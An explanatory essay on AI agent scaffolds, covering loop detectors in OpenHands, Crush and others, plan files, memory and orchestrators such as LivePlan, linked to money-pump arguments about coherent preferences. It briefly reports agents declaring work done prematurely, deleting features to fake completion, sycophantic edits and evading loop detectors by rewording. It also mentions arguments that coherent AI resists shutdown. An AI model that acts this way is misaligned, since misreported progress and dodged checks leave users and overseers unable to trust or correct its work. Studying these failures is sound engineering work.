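# Loop Detectors and Explicit Plans in AI Agents as Substitutes for Coherent Preferences

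## Agents, scaffolds and the cost of incoherent preferences

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act by running commands, editing files, clicking through web pages, and reading the results. Engineers call this software the scaffold, or often the harness. Many scaffolds are also meant to keep the agent on course. A scaffold may include a repetition detector, a rule that steps in when recent actions repeat. It may keep a plan file, a written task list that the agent rereads as it works, or run an orchestrator, a program or second model that tracks progress and orders a new plan when work stalls. These devices can make an agent act consistently even when the model alone would get stuck in a loop.

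Developers also train models inside scaffolds, which makes an older argument from decision theory relevant. According to that argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences suffers losses because of them, and some writers on AI expect those losses to push capable systems toward consistency. A scaffold that catches inconsistent behavior early changes who bears the losses and how large they are.

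### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The full record of actions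 and returned observations is called the trajectory.

The model keeps no record of its own between calls, so Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call language models stateless. They conclude that an agent's apparent persistence depends on how a person or program curates its history. If the history fed back into the prompt is incomplete, earlier decisions can be lost or reversed.

The history has to be curated because it outgrows the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Engineers measure this window in tokens (words or pieces of words). In Codex, each new prompt begins with the old one, so the text grows with every step. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the text gets longer, even before the window is full. It attributes this partly to the design of the models, which relate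 every token to every other. A thousand tokens make a million such pairs, and a hundred thousand make ten billion. Isabella He (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, adds that developers may end up paying for old text that no longer helps the agent.

The scaffold usually handles this by compressing the trajectory, either replacing older parts with a summary or deleting them. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarizes its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compression can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. For example, a summary might omit why the agent rejected a design forty steps earlier.

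A scaffold also needs a stopping rule, since the model may keep producing tool calls indefinitely. Common agent frameworks offer a cap on the number of turns, but developers can leave it out or put it in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for cycles without an effective limit and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. In one case, a web-search routine kept calling the model as long as it output more search calls, and each round made the prompt longer.

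### The money pump

Preferences are coherent when they fit together. The simplest way for them not to fit is a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of scores can express this, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Suppose also that each preference is strong enough for the agent to pay one cent to act on it. It starts with A and a dollar, and a trader offers one swap after another:

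| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A | $1.00 |
| 1 | A | C | $0.99 |
| 2 | C | B | $0.98 |
| 3 | B | A | $0.97 |

The agent now holds what it held at the start and is three cents poorer, although at every swap it preferred what it received to what it gave up. The trader can then repeat the cycle. With a fee *f* per swap, *n* rounds cost 3*nf*, so a one-cent fee adds up to thirty cents after ten rounds and ninety-nine cents after thirty-three. Philosophers call this a money pump.

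*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) tells the story with pizza toppings and charges for only one swap per round. Someone about to receive a mushroom slice pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy (here, keeping the first slice and the penny) does better in one respect and no worse in any. According to Yudkowsky, a whole family of theorems shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it gave every outcome a number, weighted the numbers by probabilities, and chose the action with the highest average, which economists call maximizing expected utility. He allows that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve.

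The claim matters in AI safety because people use it to argue that advanced systems are likely to gather resources and resist shutdown. They argue that if these systems avoid dominated strategies, they will look like maximizers of expected utility, which are likely to behave in those ways. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley disputes the step from avoiding dominated strategies to looking like an expected-utility maximizer. The most often cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it contains nothing about dominated strategies. Connecting the axioms to dominated strategies requires a money-pump argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails.

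Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person may have no preference between them and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If the person were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so they must instead have a gap in their preferences. A trader might lead an agent with such a gap from the egg-plus-dollar to the album and then to the plain egg, losing the dollar. But the agent's preferences don't require it to make either trade, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy resembles what decision theorists call resolute choice, in that past choices constrain later ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites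 Petersen's formal version of this reply, along with Bales's point that behaving like an expected-utility maximizer can have substantial drawbacks and bring only limited benefits.

The objection does not affect the argument against cyclic preferences. In the discussion under the post, a commenter offered a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps cannot have cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted it as a theorem but replied that it establishes only the absence of cycles. That is enough for the question of agents that go in circles. The two sides dispute whether a system ends up with a full utility function, but they agree that an agent with strictly cyclic preferences risks paying to end up where it began.

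However, an agent's behavior may not be enough to show that its preferences are incoherent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly out and back. The traveler ends up at the starting point with less money, but this is not a money pump, because the traveler wanted the trip. Thornley adds that when an agent does not know what trades are coming, or cannot reason ahead, a loss may be due to its ignorance rather than its preferences. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the arguments apply only to entities that have preferences their choices could thwart. It is not obvious that a language model in a scaffold has such preferences.

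### Circles in a coding agent's work

A coding agent can go round a preference cycle without a trader, because it can both propose swaps and accept them. Suppose it must decide where a program should keep its users' settings. It starts with a plain file, then judges environment variables easier to deploy and rewrites the code. Next it judges a database safer than environment variables and rewrites the code again. Finally it judges a plain file simpler than a database and switches back. Each judgment is reasonable on its own, since each appeals to a different virtue, but together they form the cycle from the table. The agent loses steps instead of money. If a rewrite takes eight steps of editing and testing, one round takes twenty-four, and an agent with a limit of a hundred steps can go round four times before it has only four steps left for everything else. Each rewrite also adds text to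 the context window, which brings earlier reasoning closer to being compressed.

When an agent switches between only two designs, such as from a file to a database and back, its preferences contain no cycle at any one moment. Either its preference or its information must have changed along the way. Going back was sensible if tests showed that the database was too slow, but if the agent learned nothing new, it was thrashing (undoing its own work without net progress). Thrashing differs from a loop in the narrow sense, where the agent repeats an earlier action and gets the same result. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions that users had marked as bad, counts three or more identical or similar tool calls in a row as one sign of a stuck agent.

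Agents sometimes undo and redo their own work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code, running five models between them, to refactor 60 small, already clean Java codebases (tidy the code without changing what it does). They made the request ten times in a row and never said what to change. The agents edited the code in all but 454 of the 3,000 turns. In the 50 codebases that were algorithm problems, GPT-5.4 created and later deleted an average of 13 code elements per codebase, against 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Deleting an element and later restoring it was rarer, averaging 1.32 times per codebase for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 for each of the two Claude models. Standard measures of code quality improved sharply after the first turn and then hardly changed.

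A money pump would produce this pattern, with the user as the trader. Jiang and colleagues attribute it instead to sycophancy, in which the agent makes an edit because someone asked for one. Their data give this explanation some support. In the student projects that made up the rest of the set, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it also stated that no change was needed. An agent that edited because it preferred the new version would not say that no change was needed. But compliance is a better explanation for why the agents kept editing than for why an edit would restore what an earlier one had removed.

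*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that worked alone on real bug reports from open-source projects. It covers 914 failed runs in which the agent had edited the right functions but still delivered a wrong fix. In 29.1% of them, the agent had made at least three attempts on the right file, and none survived into the final version. In a further 10.6%, it had come close to the reference solution and then spoiled it. In one GPT-5 run, on a bug involving two-digit years in web dates, the agent rewrote the correct passage at turn 22 and reworked it at turn 28. Two more edits failed because the text it tried to replace was no longer there, and it finally submitted a change to an unrelated file. In five runs, the agent produced a fix identical to the reference and later destroyed it. When the researchers resubmitted those fixes, they passed all the tests.

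These numbers establish that circling is common and makes agents less likely to succeed, but not why it happens. Repeated failed attempts were far more frequent in the longest quarter of runs (52.9%) than in the shortest (10.5%), which might mean that long histories confuse agents or that confused agents take longer. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports from earlier studies that failed runs are 12 to 82% longer than successful ones. It also notes that scaffolds complicate comparisons of run length, since some cut runs off early and others allow many more steps.

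### What reinforcement learning penalizes

If circling costs an agent its success, one might expect training to remove it. How far it does so depends on the way training assigns blame. In reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. For agents the thing that receives a score is usually a whole trajectory. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, who trained a small model to use websites, had it attempt each task several times and compared the attempts with one another. The result of the comparison is the advantage, a number for how much better or worse a trajectory did than its group:

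*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward of trajectory *i*. If two of four attempts succeed with reward 1 and two fail with reward 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. The update applies the same advantage to everything the model wrote in a trajectory, raising the probability of that text if the advantage is positive and lowering it if negative.

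If one of the two successful attempts contains a pointless switch to another design and back, its advantage is still +1, so the update reinforces the detour along with the fix. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues more generally that trajectory-level advantages are too coarse to capture what single steps contributed, and proposes merging several attempts into one graph to score the steps separately.

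Developers can also put a price on effort directly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose reward falls as a trajectory uses more tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty for an amount of effort *x* is

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *k* and *q* set the curvature. One more unit of effort then costs about (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*). With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, values picked only for illustration, that is 0.5 when the agent has spent 3 units and 0.1 when it has spent 99. Cursor chose the shape so that the model would be quick on easy tasks and could take its time on hard ones. A side effect is that the same wasted swap costs less in a long task, and long tasks are where the thrashing in Kim and colleagues' data was concentrated.

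How the advantage is calculated also affects how heavily a detour is penalized. Suppose four attempts all succeed and one loses 0.02 of its reward for a detour. Under the formula above, that attempt's advantage is about −1.7, a heavy penalty for a small fault. Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation because it magnifies small differences like this one, so the same attempt gets an advantage of −0.015.

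Under this setup, training directly penalizes an inconsistency only if it lowers reward in training episodes, and the whole debate starts from this premise. Suppose a task needs 25 steps, the limit is 40, and only success is rewarded. An agent that makes one needless eight-step round trip finishes at step 33 and still gets the full reward, but an agent that makes two such trips would need 41 steps, so it runs out and gets zero. The same tendency may be behind both runs, and whether training discourages it depends on how much slack the limit allows. Training doesn't directly penalize a cycle among options that never come up together in training. A model might still become more consistent in situations it never encountered, as a by-product of what it learned in others, but experiments are needed to show how far that happens.

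Scaffolds change how much reward an agent loses by going in circles. Cursor trains its model in the same scaffold that its customers use, so that training resembles deployment as closely as possible. In such a setup, any device that interrupts a loop or holds the agent to a plan is also active while rewards are being calculated. One view is that this weakens the pressure toward coherence, since a loop that the scaffold cuts short after a few steps hardly lowers the reward. Another is that it teaches the model to rely on stable plans, because the agent kept to a plan in the trajectories that earn rewards. Some researchers explain the problem without preferences. They think agents go in circles because they have lost the record of what they already tried, and that restoring the record changes what agents remember but not what they prefer.

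## How repetition detectors catch and interrupt loops

A repetition detector is a short piece of ordinary code that runs between the model's calls. It has no information about the agent's goals and works only from the trajectory. The usual design has four steps:

1. The scaffold normalizes the tool call, so that differences in formatting do not count. Two searches that list the same arguments in a different order become the same text.
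2. It joins the call to the result that came back. The pair is the step's signature.
3. It compares the signature with those of earlier steps, usually a window of recent ones.
4. If the number of matches reaches a threshold, it steps in, for example by adding a warning to the prompt or ending the run.

*DeLoop* (2026) defines the signature of step *t* as *x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is the tool call, κ is the normalization and *o*ₜ is the observation that the call returned. Step *t* is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. In one example, an agent must count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. The agent runs the same search three times without marking anything and gets the same coordinates each time, so the last two calls are repeats. A repeated call that returns something new does not count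 as a repeat, so an agent can reread a log file that has grown since it last looked.

Some detectors compare tool calls but not their results. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold that turns each tool name and its arguments into a short code, keeps the 20 most recent codes, and catches a loop within three repetitions. The scaffold's older safeguards counted any repeated use of the same type of tool, so they could mistake an agent reading several different files for a stuck one. A detector that ignores results can act before the repeated call runs, but it cannot tell whether a log the agent keeps checking has grown.

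### The rules in OpenHands and Crush

OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector that is on by default. It examines everything since the user's last message and flags the agent as stuck in any of five cases:

- The same action produces the same observation four times.
- The same action produces an error three times.
- The agent sends three messages in a row without user input or meaningful progress.
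- Two action-observation pairs alternate for six or more cycles.
- Errors about the context window keep recurring.

The fifth case can arise when the scaffold tries to shorten a history that is too long, fails, and tries again. The detector ignores timestamps and identification numbers but compares the thought that accompanies each action, so an agent could run the same command four times and avoid a match by wording its reason differently each time.

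huaiyuWangh, in *fix*, a code change to the coding agent Crush, added a single rule. It combines the tool name, input and output of every call in a step into one signature, and it stops the agent if any signature appears more than five times in the last ten steps. Before the change, a looping agent could continue until it had filled its context window. The rule does nothing until ten steps exist, so an agent that repeats one call from the start still makes ten calls.

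### Loops that these rules miss

Suppose an agent alternates between reading a file and running a test that fails with the same message each time. After ten steps, each signature has appeared five times. Crush requires more than five, so its rule does not fire. It won't fire later either, because any ten consecutive steps contain five of each. A loop of *p* different steps puts one signature into a window of *w* steps at most *w*/*p* times, rounded up. With the limit left at five, a window of 11 would catch the two-step loop and a window of 16 a three-step loop. But a wider window also catches more ordinary work, such as running the same passing test after every edit. huaiyuWangh included the alternating case in the rule's tests, with the expected result that the agent keeps running.

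The OpenHands alternation rule is meant to catch this kind of loop. An earlier version of its code checked whether the last six steps alternated, which implies that a "cycle" is one action and its observation. Under that definition, the rule fires at step six. If a cycle meant a full A-B round, the rule would need twelve steps and would miss the example.

Two other designs handle alternation differently. *Tool-loop detection*, in the documentation for the agent scaffold OpenClaw, describes a counter that compares each call only with the previous one. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a detector for developers who build agents on OpenRouter's software. The detector keeps a separate count for each tool, and calls to other tools do not reset that count.

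| Rule | What it counts | After ten A-B steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crush | One signature in the last ten steps | Five of each; does not fire |
| OpenHands, identical pairs | The same pair four times | Never two in a row; does not fire |
| OpenHands, alternation | Two pairs alternating | Fires at step six, if a cycle is one step |
| OpenClaw | The same call in a row | Never more than one; does not fire |
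| OpenRouter | Repeated inputs to one tool | Fires, provided A and B use different tools |

An agent can escape every rule in the table by varying its wording. The coding agent that moves a program's settings from a file to a database and back could do this five times, rewriting the code each time with new function names and comments. Each of the ten edits would then have different arguments and return a different listing of changes, so all ten signatures would differ. OpenRouter says its detector does not catch loops in which the inputs change between calls. This matters for the argument about coherence because an agent that reverses its own decisions resembles a money pump more closely than one that rereads a file. The detectors are best at catching exact repetition, which can occur without any conflict of preferences.

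Detecting reversals requires comparing versions of the code itself. Jiang and colleagues, whose refactoring agents deleted and restored their own work, looked for code elements that disappeared in one version and reappeared in a later one. They also measured the share of each turn's edits that fell on elements the agent had already changed. The search for restored elements could miss a function that comes back under a new name, but repeated edits to the same place would still raise that share.

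*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) applies a similar check to systems in which a model repeatedly modifies a program, building each version from an earlier one. In the median of 121 runs, about 30% of added lines were byte-for-byte identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share rose during 118 of the runs. The lines that returned typically did so five iterations after they were deleted. Some may have been worth restoring, so a scaffold that acted on every match could also interrupt useful work.

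A detector can also match more loosely. The scaffold in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) detects repeated sequences of actions and stretches of broadly similar behavior. When it finds a similar stretch, it warns the model that the pattern may indicate too little progress, while noting that the actions may differ.

### Repetition that is part of the job

False alarms are unavoidable because some tools are meant to be called repeatedly. An agent that starts a long build may check every minute whether the build has finished and get "still running" twenty times. The call and the result are the same each time, so even a detector that compares results will report a loop.

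OpenClaw deals with this by exempting tools that wait, poll or take screenshots. OpenRouter lets the developer choose, for each tool, which inputs to compare when deciding whether two calls are the same, or turn counting off. The developer can use the same setting to make the detector ignore a timestamp that changes with every call, which fixes one of the gaps described above. However, someone has to think through each tool in advance.

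Reading a long file page by page is less likely to be mistaken for a loop. The coding scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive calls with identical arguments, so a request for the next page ends the streak.

### Warning, refusing and halting

Once a detector fires, the scaffold has to respond. OpenRouter's responses get stronger as the repetition count grows. With its recommended settings, the software records the loop at a count of two, refuses the repeated call at three and ends the run at six. Developers can also add a warning or have a stronger model take a turn. None of these responses changes the model's weights, although during training they can affect which trajectories earn a reward.

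A warning uses only a few tokens, but the model can ignore it. OpenClaw adds a note to the third identical call in a row and ends the turn at the twentieth, so an agent can waste many calls in between. The coding scaffold in the harness study is stricter. It inserts a reminder at five identical calls and ends the run at eight if they keep failing in the same way.

How well warnings work seems to depend on what the agent has to do next. In *RADAgent* (2026), an agent for processing genetic sequencing data tended to repeat a tool call when it should have finished, so it only had to stop. The scaffold prompted the model to write its summary 14 times, which ended the loop in 12 cases. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave written warnings to an agent that operated a desktop computer through screenshots and needed to find another way forward. After a warning, it repeated the exact same action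 61.5% of the time, and 92.8% of the cases ended in failure. In one case, the agent kept trying to switch on a toggle, and the written reflection was just an instruction to try again.

Refusing the call saves the resources needed to run it and gives the model an error message to respond to. A false alarm does more harm here, since the agent loses access to a call it may need. The model can also keep requesting the blocked call, so OpenRouter warns developers who enable refusal without setting a stopping point for the run.

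Halting the agent reliably stops the spending, but it also removes any chance of the agent recovering by itself. OpenRouter reduces this drawback by closing unfinished calls cleanly, so the user can resume the conversation later.

A limit on the number of turns stops any loop the detector misses, provided that developers put it in the right place. A cap on an inner call, for instance, may not stop a loop around it. Hou and colleagues built a scanner, IAL-Scan, to check for this problem. It maps how model calls, tools and retries can lead back to one another and tests whether a limit covers each closed path. In 65 of the 68 faults they confirmed, the loop could exhaust the budget for model calls. The scanner filters out harmless cycles, such as reading page by page, and does not cover agents that stay within their limits but make no progress.

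### CANDID: choosing among other actions

Lee and Choi's own method starts from the observation that a small model stuck in a loop can often produce a better action if the scaffold samples it several times. In one example, an agent kept pressing the paste shortcut although the clipboard was empty. In another sample at the same point, the model typed the web address directly.

Before each proposed action runs, CANDID checks it against rules that take little compute. With the main settings, the rules look back over five actions and fire when the proposal would be the third of its kind, such as a third click near the same spot or a third scroll. A separate rule looks for cycles of two to four actions. The model then judges whether it is really stuck, using a prompt that omits the rules' evidence to avoid biasing the answer. If it judges that it is stuck, the scaffold samples four new actions,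 discards those that match the loop, and has the model choose among the rest. If no usable action remains, the original one runs.

On 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, CANDID raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from 35.3% to 38.8% with a limit of 50 steps. A written warning alone raised it to 37.0%. Across three models and two step limits, CANDID's gains ranged from 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. Some of the gains came from a second component, which accepts the agent's claim to have finished only if all the sampled actions agree. OpenCUA-7B, which used only that component, gained the most. Qwen3-VL-8B used only loop recovery and gained 2.0 points at each limit, though results varied by one to two points between runs. Agents freed from a loop sometimes failed anyway by declaring success too early.

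Intervening too readily removed most of the benefit. When Lee and Choi set the rules for Qwen3-VL-8B to fire at the second repetition, its success rate fell from 34.8% to 33.0%, almost the level without CANDID. Sampling several actions at every step was worse, cutting the larger model's rate to 23.5%. When CANDID intervened only as needed, it added about 10% to the running time. Lee and Choi acknowledge that it may miss longer or irregular cycles.

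### LoopRoute: handing over to a stronger model

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, used repetition to decide when a large language model should take over from a cheaper model. Most of their experiments concern Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. Their system, LoopRoute, records each action with the observable state in which Jev took it, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. The record leaves out the step number and the growing history because these change even in a loop. If Jev proposes an action that the agent has already taken twice in the same state, LoopRoute discards the proposal and lets a large language model choose up to two actions before Jev resumes.

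In one household task, the agent, Jev, had to put a cooled tomato in the microwave. It put in an uncooled one, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. LoopRoute intercepted Jev's third attempt to examine the microwave, and the language model opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, it had not finished by the 100-step limit.

LoopRoute raised Jev's average success rate across seven language models from 77.6% to 98.6% on household tasks, from 39.0% to 99.1% on a navigation benchmark called MapReader, and from 54.0% to 84.1% on cooking games. On the household and navigation tasks, its success rates were within a percentage point of those reached when the language model chose every action, and its average costs were 71% and 31% lower, respectively.

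Yu and colleagues also tested whether preventing repetition was enough for the agent to complete its tasks. In one comparison, the system replaced each repeated action with Jev's next-best choice and never called the language model. On MapReader, this cut excess repetitions from 5,462 to 42, but the agent completed only 62% of tasks. With help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it made more excess repetitions (282) but completed 97%.

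Timing mattered as well. When the system called on another language model at random moments for about the same number of actions, MapReader success was 74%, compared with 99% for LoopRoute. Part of that gap may be due to how long each intervention lasted, since the random version returned control after a single action.

These runs also suggest how false alarms would affect a scaffold that halts when it detects a loop. Without help, Jev took some action at least three times in the same state in 159 of the 334 tasks, and 24 of those tasks still ended in success. A rule that stopped the run at the third repetition would have prevented those 24 successes. With LoopRoute, a false alarm leads to at most two actions by the language model.

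Cooking showed where the approach fails. A wrong action can destroy an ingredient that the recipe requires, and the game is then lost. Yu and colleagues counted how 100 games ended:

| Agent | Won | Lost after an irreversible action | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 54 | 3 | 43 |
| Jev, next-best action when repeating | 66 | 13 | 21 |
| Jev with LoopRoute (DeepSeek) | 83 | 11 | 2 |
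| DeepSeek alone | 92 | 6 | 0 |

Breaking the loops nearly eliminated the games that ran out of steps, but losses to irreversible actions rose from 3 to 11. This is probably because an agent stuck in a loop does little further damage, while one that escapes has more chances to ruin the dish. A stronger helper, GPT-6-Astra, won all 100 games when it chose every action but 83 when it stepped in only after repetitions, and all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. Such a mistake happens once, before there is any repetition to detect, so Yu and colleagues propose checking irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

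## How plan files, memory and orchestrators keep an agent on course

Repetition detectors act only after an agent has started repeating itself, but plan files, memory and orchestrators can act earlier because they show the model a past decision or an outside assessment before it chooses its next step. How well they keep an agent on course depends on what they store, who may change it, and when the model sees it again.

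### A feature list that outlasts the session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) deals with software projects too large for one context window. The agent works in sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic compares this to engineers who work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift.

Summarizing the history was not enough to keep the agent on course between sessions. Given only a short request, such as to build a copy of the claude.ai website, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in two ways. It tried to build too much at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see how much already worked, and declare the job done.

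Anthropic's solution gives the first session a different task from the others. It prepares three files and makes a first entry in git, a program that keeps a history of every saved version of the code:

- The feature list breaks the request into requirements that an agent can test one by one. For the claude.ai copy, it had more than 200 entries. Each has a description, steps for checking it and a field called "passes", which starts as false.
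- The progress file is a log of what the sessions have done.
- The setup script starts the application, so later sessions don't have to work out how.

One entry in the feature list covers the new-chat button. To test it, the agent opens the main page, clicks the button, and confirms that a new conversation appears with a welcome screen and a line in the sidebar.

A later session begins by reading the progress file, the feature list and the recent git history. It runs the setup script and tests that the application still works. Then it picks the most important unfinished feature, builds it, commits the code to git and records the work in the progress file. Anthropic also asks each session to leave the code documented and free of major bugs.

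According to JR Academy, a training company that explains the design, later sessions may only switch "passes" from false to true in the feature list, and they may not remove or rewrite the tests. Without this rule, an agent could make the list look complete by deleting a difficult feature. The list is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic found that the model was less likely to overwrite such files improperly. However, AI Engineer, a conference organizer, points out in its notes on a talk about the design that the format does not prevent a destructive edit. The rule is an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it. For a firmer guarantee, a developer could have the scaffold reject any change to the file other than switching "passes" from false to true.

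The feature list specifies what the application must do but not how. It would not stop the agent described earlier from continuing to move a program's settings between a plain file, environment variables and a database, because an entry such as "a user can change the display language" passes with any of the three. The progress file or the git history might stop it, but only if the agent recorded in an earlier session why it chose the plain file. Otherwise, the agent sees the choice without the reason in the next session and may reconsider it.

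Anthropic's follow-up post, *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), reports that the earlier design raised Claude's performance well above the baseline. ZenML, which collects case studies of language models in use, also credits browser automation, which let the agent test the application as a user would. Because the design combined several changes, the improvement does not show what the plan file did by itself.

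### Memory that the model edits

Unlike a feature list, the files in Anthropic's *Memory tool* have no fixed structure or editing restrictions. The model can create, read, update and delete files in a memory directory that persists between conversations, while the developer decides where to store the data. The model opens files when it needs them instead of starting with all of them loaded, which keeps the context window free for the current task.

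This flexibility makes memory a weaker restraint on reversals. If the agent changes its mind about the database, it can also change the note that recommended the plain file, so the note may no longer discourage the reversal. An append-only log would at least preserve the earlier decision and show how often the agent had reversed it.

The model also has to look up the stored information. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* compared ways of managing context across four models and 176 matched settings. Some of these let the model recover text that the scaffold had removed from its context, but the models rarely did so, and having the option did not make them more accurate. Removed tool output differs from a memory file that the model wrote on purpose, but both are useful only if the model detects that something is missing. Anthropic's setup avoids part of this problem because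 the agent reads the progress file at the start of each session, whether or not it has detected a gap.

### Orchestrators and stall counters

An orchestrator takes some of the judgment away from the agent that does the work. In its follow-up design, Anthropic split a coding project among three agents: a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator. The generator is therefore no longer the only judge of whether its work is good enough.

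Magentic-One, a system Microsoft released in 2024, is an early example of an orchestrator that also decides when a plan has failed. The orchestrator directs several specialized agents and keeps two written records. The task ledger holds the known facts, the facts still to find and the plan. After each step, the orchestrator records in a progress ledger whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do.

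The orchestrator adds one to a stall counter if the answers show that the team is repeating itself or making no progress. Once the count passes a limit, the orchestrator stops assigning steps, reviews what went wrong, updates the facts and writes a new plan.

Suppose the limit is two, and the settings agent has a working version that uses a plain file. It rewrites the code to use environment variables, then a database, then a plain file again. If the orchestrator judges that none of these rewrites made progress, the count reaches three and triggers a new plan. Unlike a repetition detector, a model that reads the history can recognize an earlier design even when it is worded differently.

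The orchestrator might also mistake every rewrite for progress, since each came with a sensible reason. When it replans, it may return to a plan it dropped two plans earlier if it no longer has a record of why it dropped it. The agents would then switch designs less often but still cycle through the same ones.

| Device | What it stores | Who may change it | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
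| Feature list | Requirements, tests and whether each passes | The first session writes it; later ones may only mark features as passing | At the start of each session |
| Progress file | A log of completed work | Every session | At the start of each session |
| Memory directory | Whatever the model chose to record | The model | When the model opens a file |
| Task and progress ledgers | Facts, the plan and assessments of progress | The orchestrator | The orchestrator updates them as it works; the other agents get its instructions |

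### LivePlan: rules that judge, a model that advises

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that one model should not both judge a run and advise on it. A model asked to diagnose a problem and recommend a correction tends to find a problem even when the run is going well. Their system, LivePlan, judges runs with fixed rules and consults a second model only for advice.

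LivePlan works on top of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs. SWE-agent's instructions contain a short plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. After the agent proposes an action, but before the action runs, LivePlan assigns it to one of these phases. It also adds the action to a graph of the trajectory, in which a return to an earlier action appears as a backward link. The rules then check for ten signs of trouble:

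| Type | Signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Plan violation | Patching before finding the relevant code; finishing without a patch; submitting without validation | Block the action and give advice |
| Oscillation | Repeated cycles of reasoning; repeated cycles of actions | Block the action and give advice |
| Stagnation | Too many steps in a row spent navigating, reproducing, patching or validating | Run the action, then give advice |
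| Repeated action | Returning to an earlier action | Run the action, then give advice |

Stagnation means more than seven consecutive steps in one phase. Liu and colleagues based this threshold on runs without LivePlan, where the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent fixed the bug and 7.61 when it failed. They let stagnating agents continue because a difficult bug may need a long search. After rejecting five actions in a row, LivePlan lets the next one through so that the run cannot stall.

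The advice is either a stock message or a recommendation from a stronger model. The stock message for a cycle of actions describes the repetition and prompts the agent to consider whether the action can help. The stronger model writes a recommendation if at least five steps have passed since its last one, using the bug report, the recent steps, its previous advice and the stock message. It suggests only the next step, to avoid committing the agent to a long plan that may be wrong.

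An older system, SAGE, shows why that matters, because an agent can follow a mistaken plan as consistently as a good one. In SAGE, a stronger model studies a completed run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. One such plan directed the agent to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch, although it had fixed the same bug without the plan. Overall, SAGE lowered the success rate of two of the three models that Liu and colleagues tested.

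On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs and other issues from real projects, LivePlan had the highest success rate with every model:

| Model | SWE-agent alone | Stock messages only | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

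On SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, it added 5.0 to 11.2 percentage points. The stronger model's advice cost at most six cents per task.

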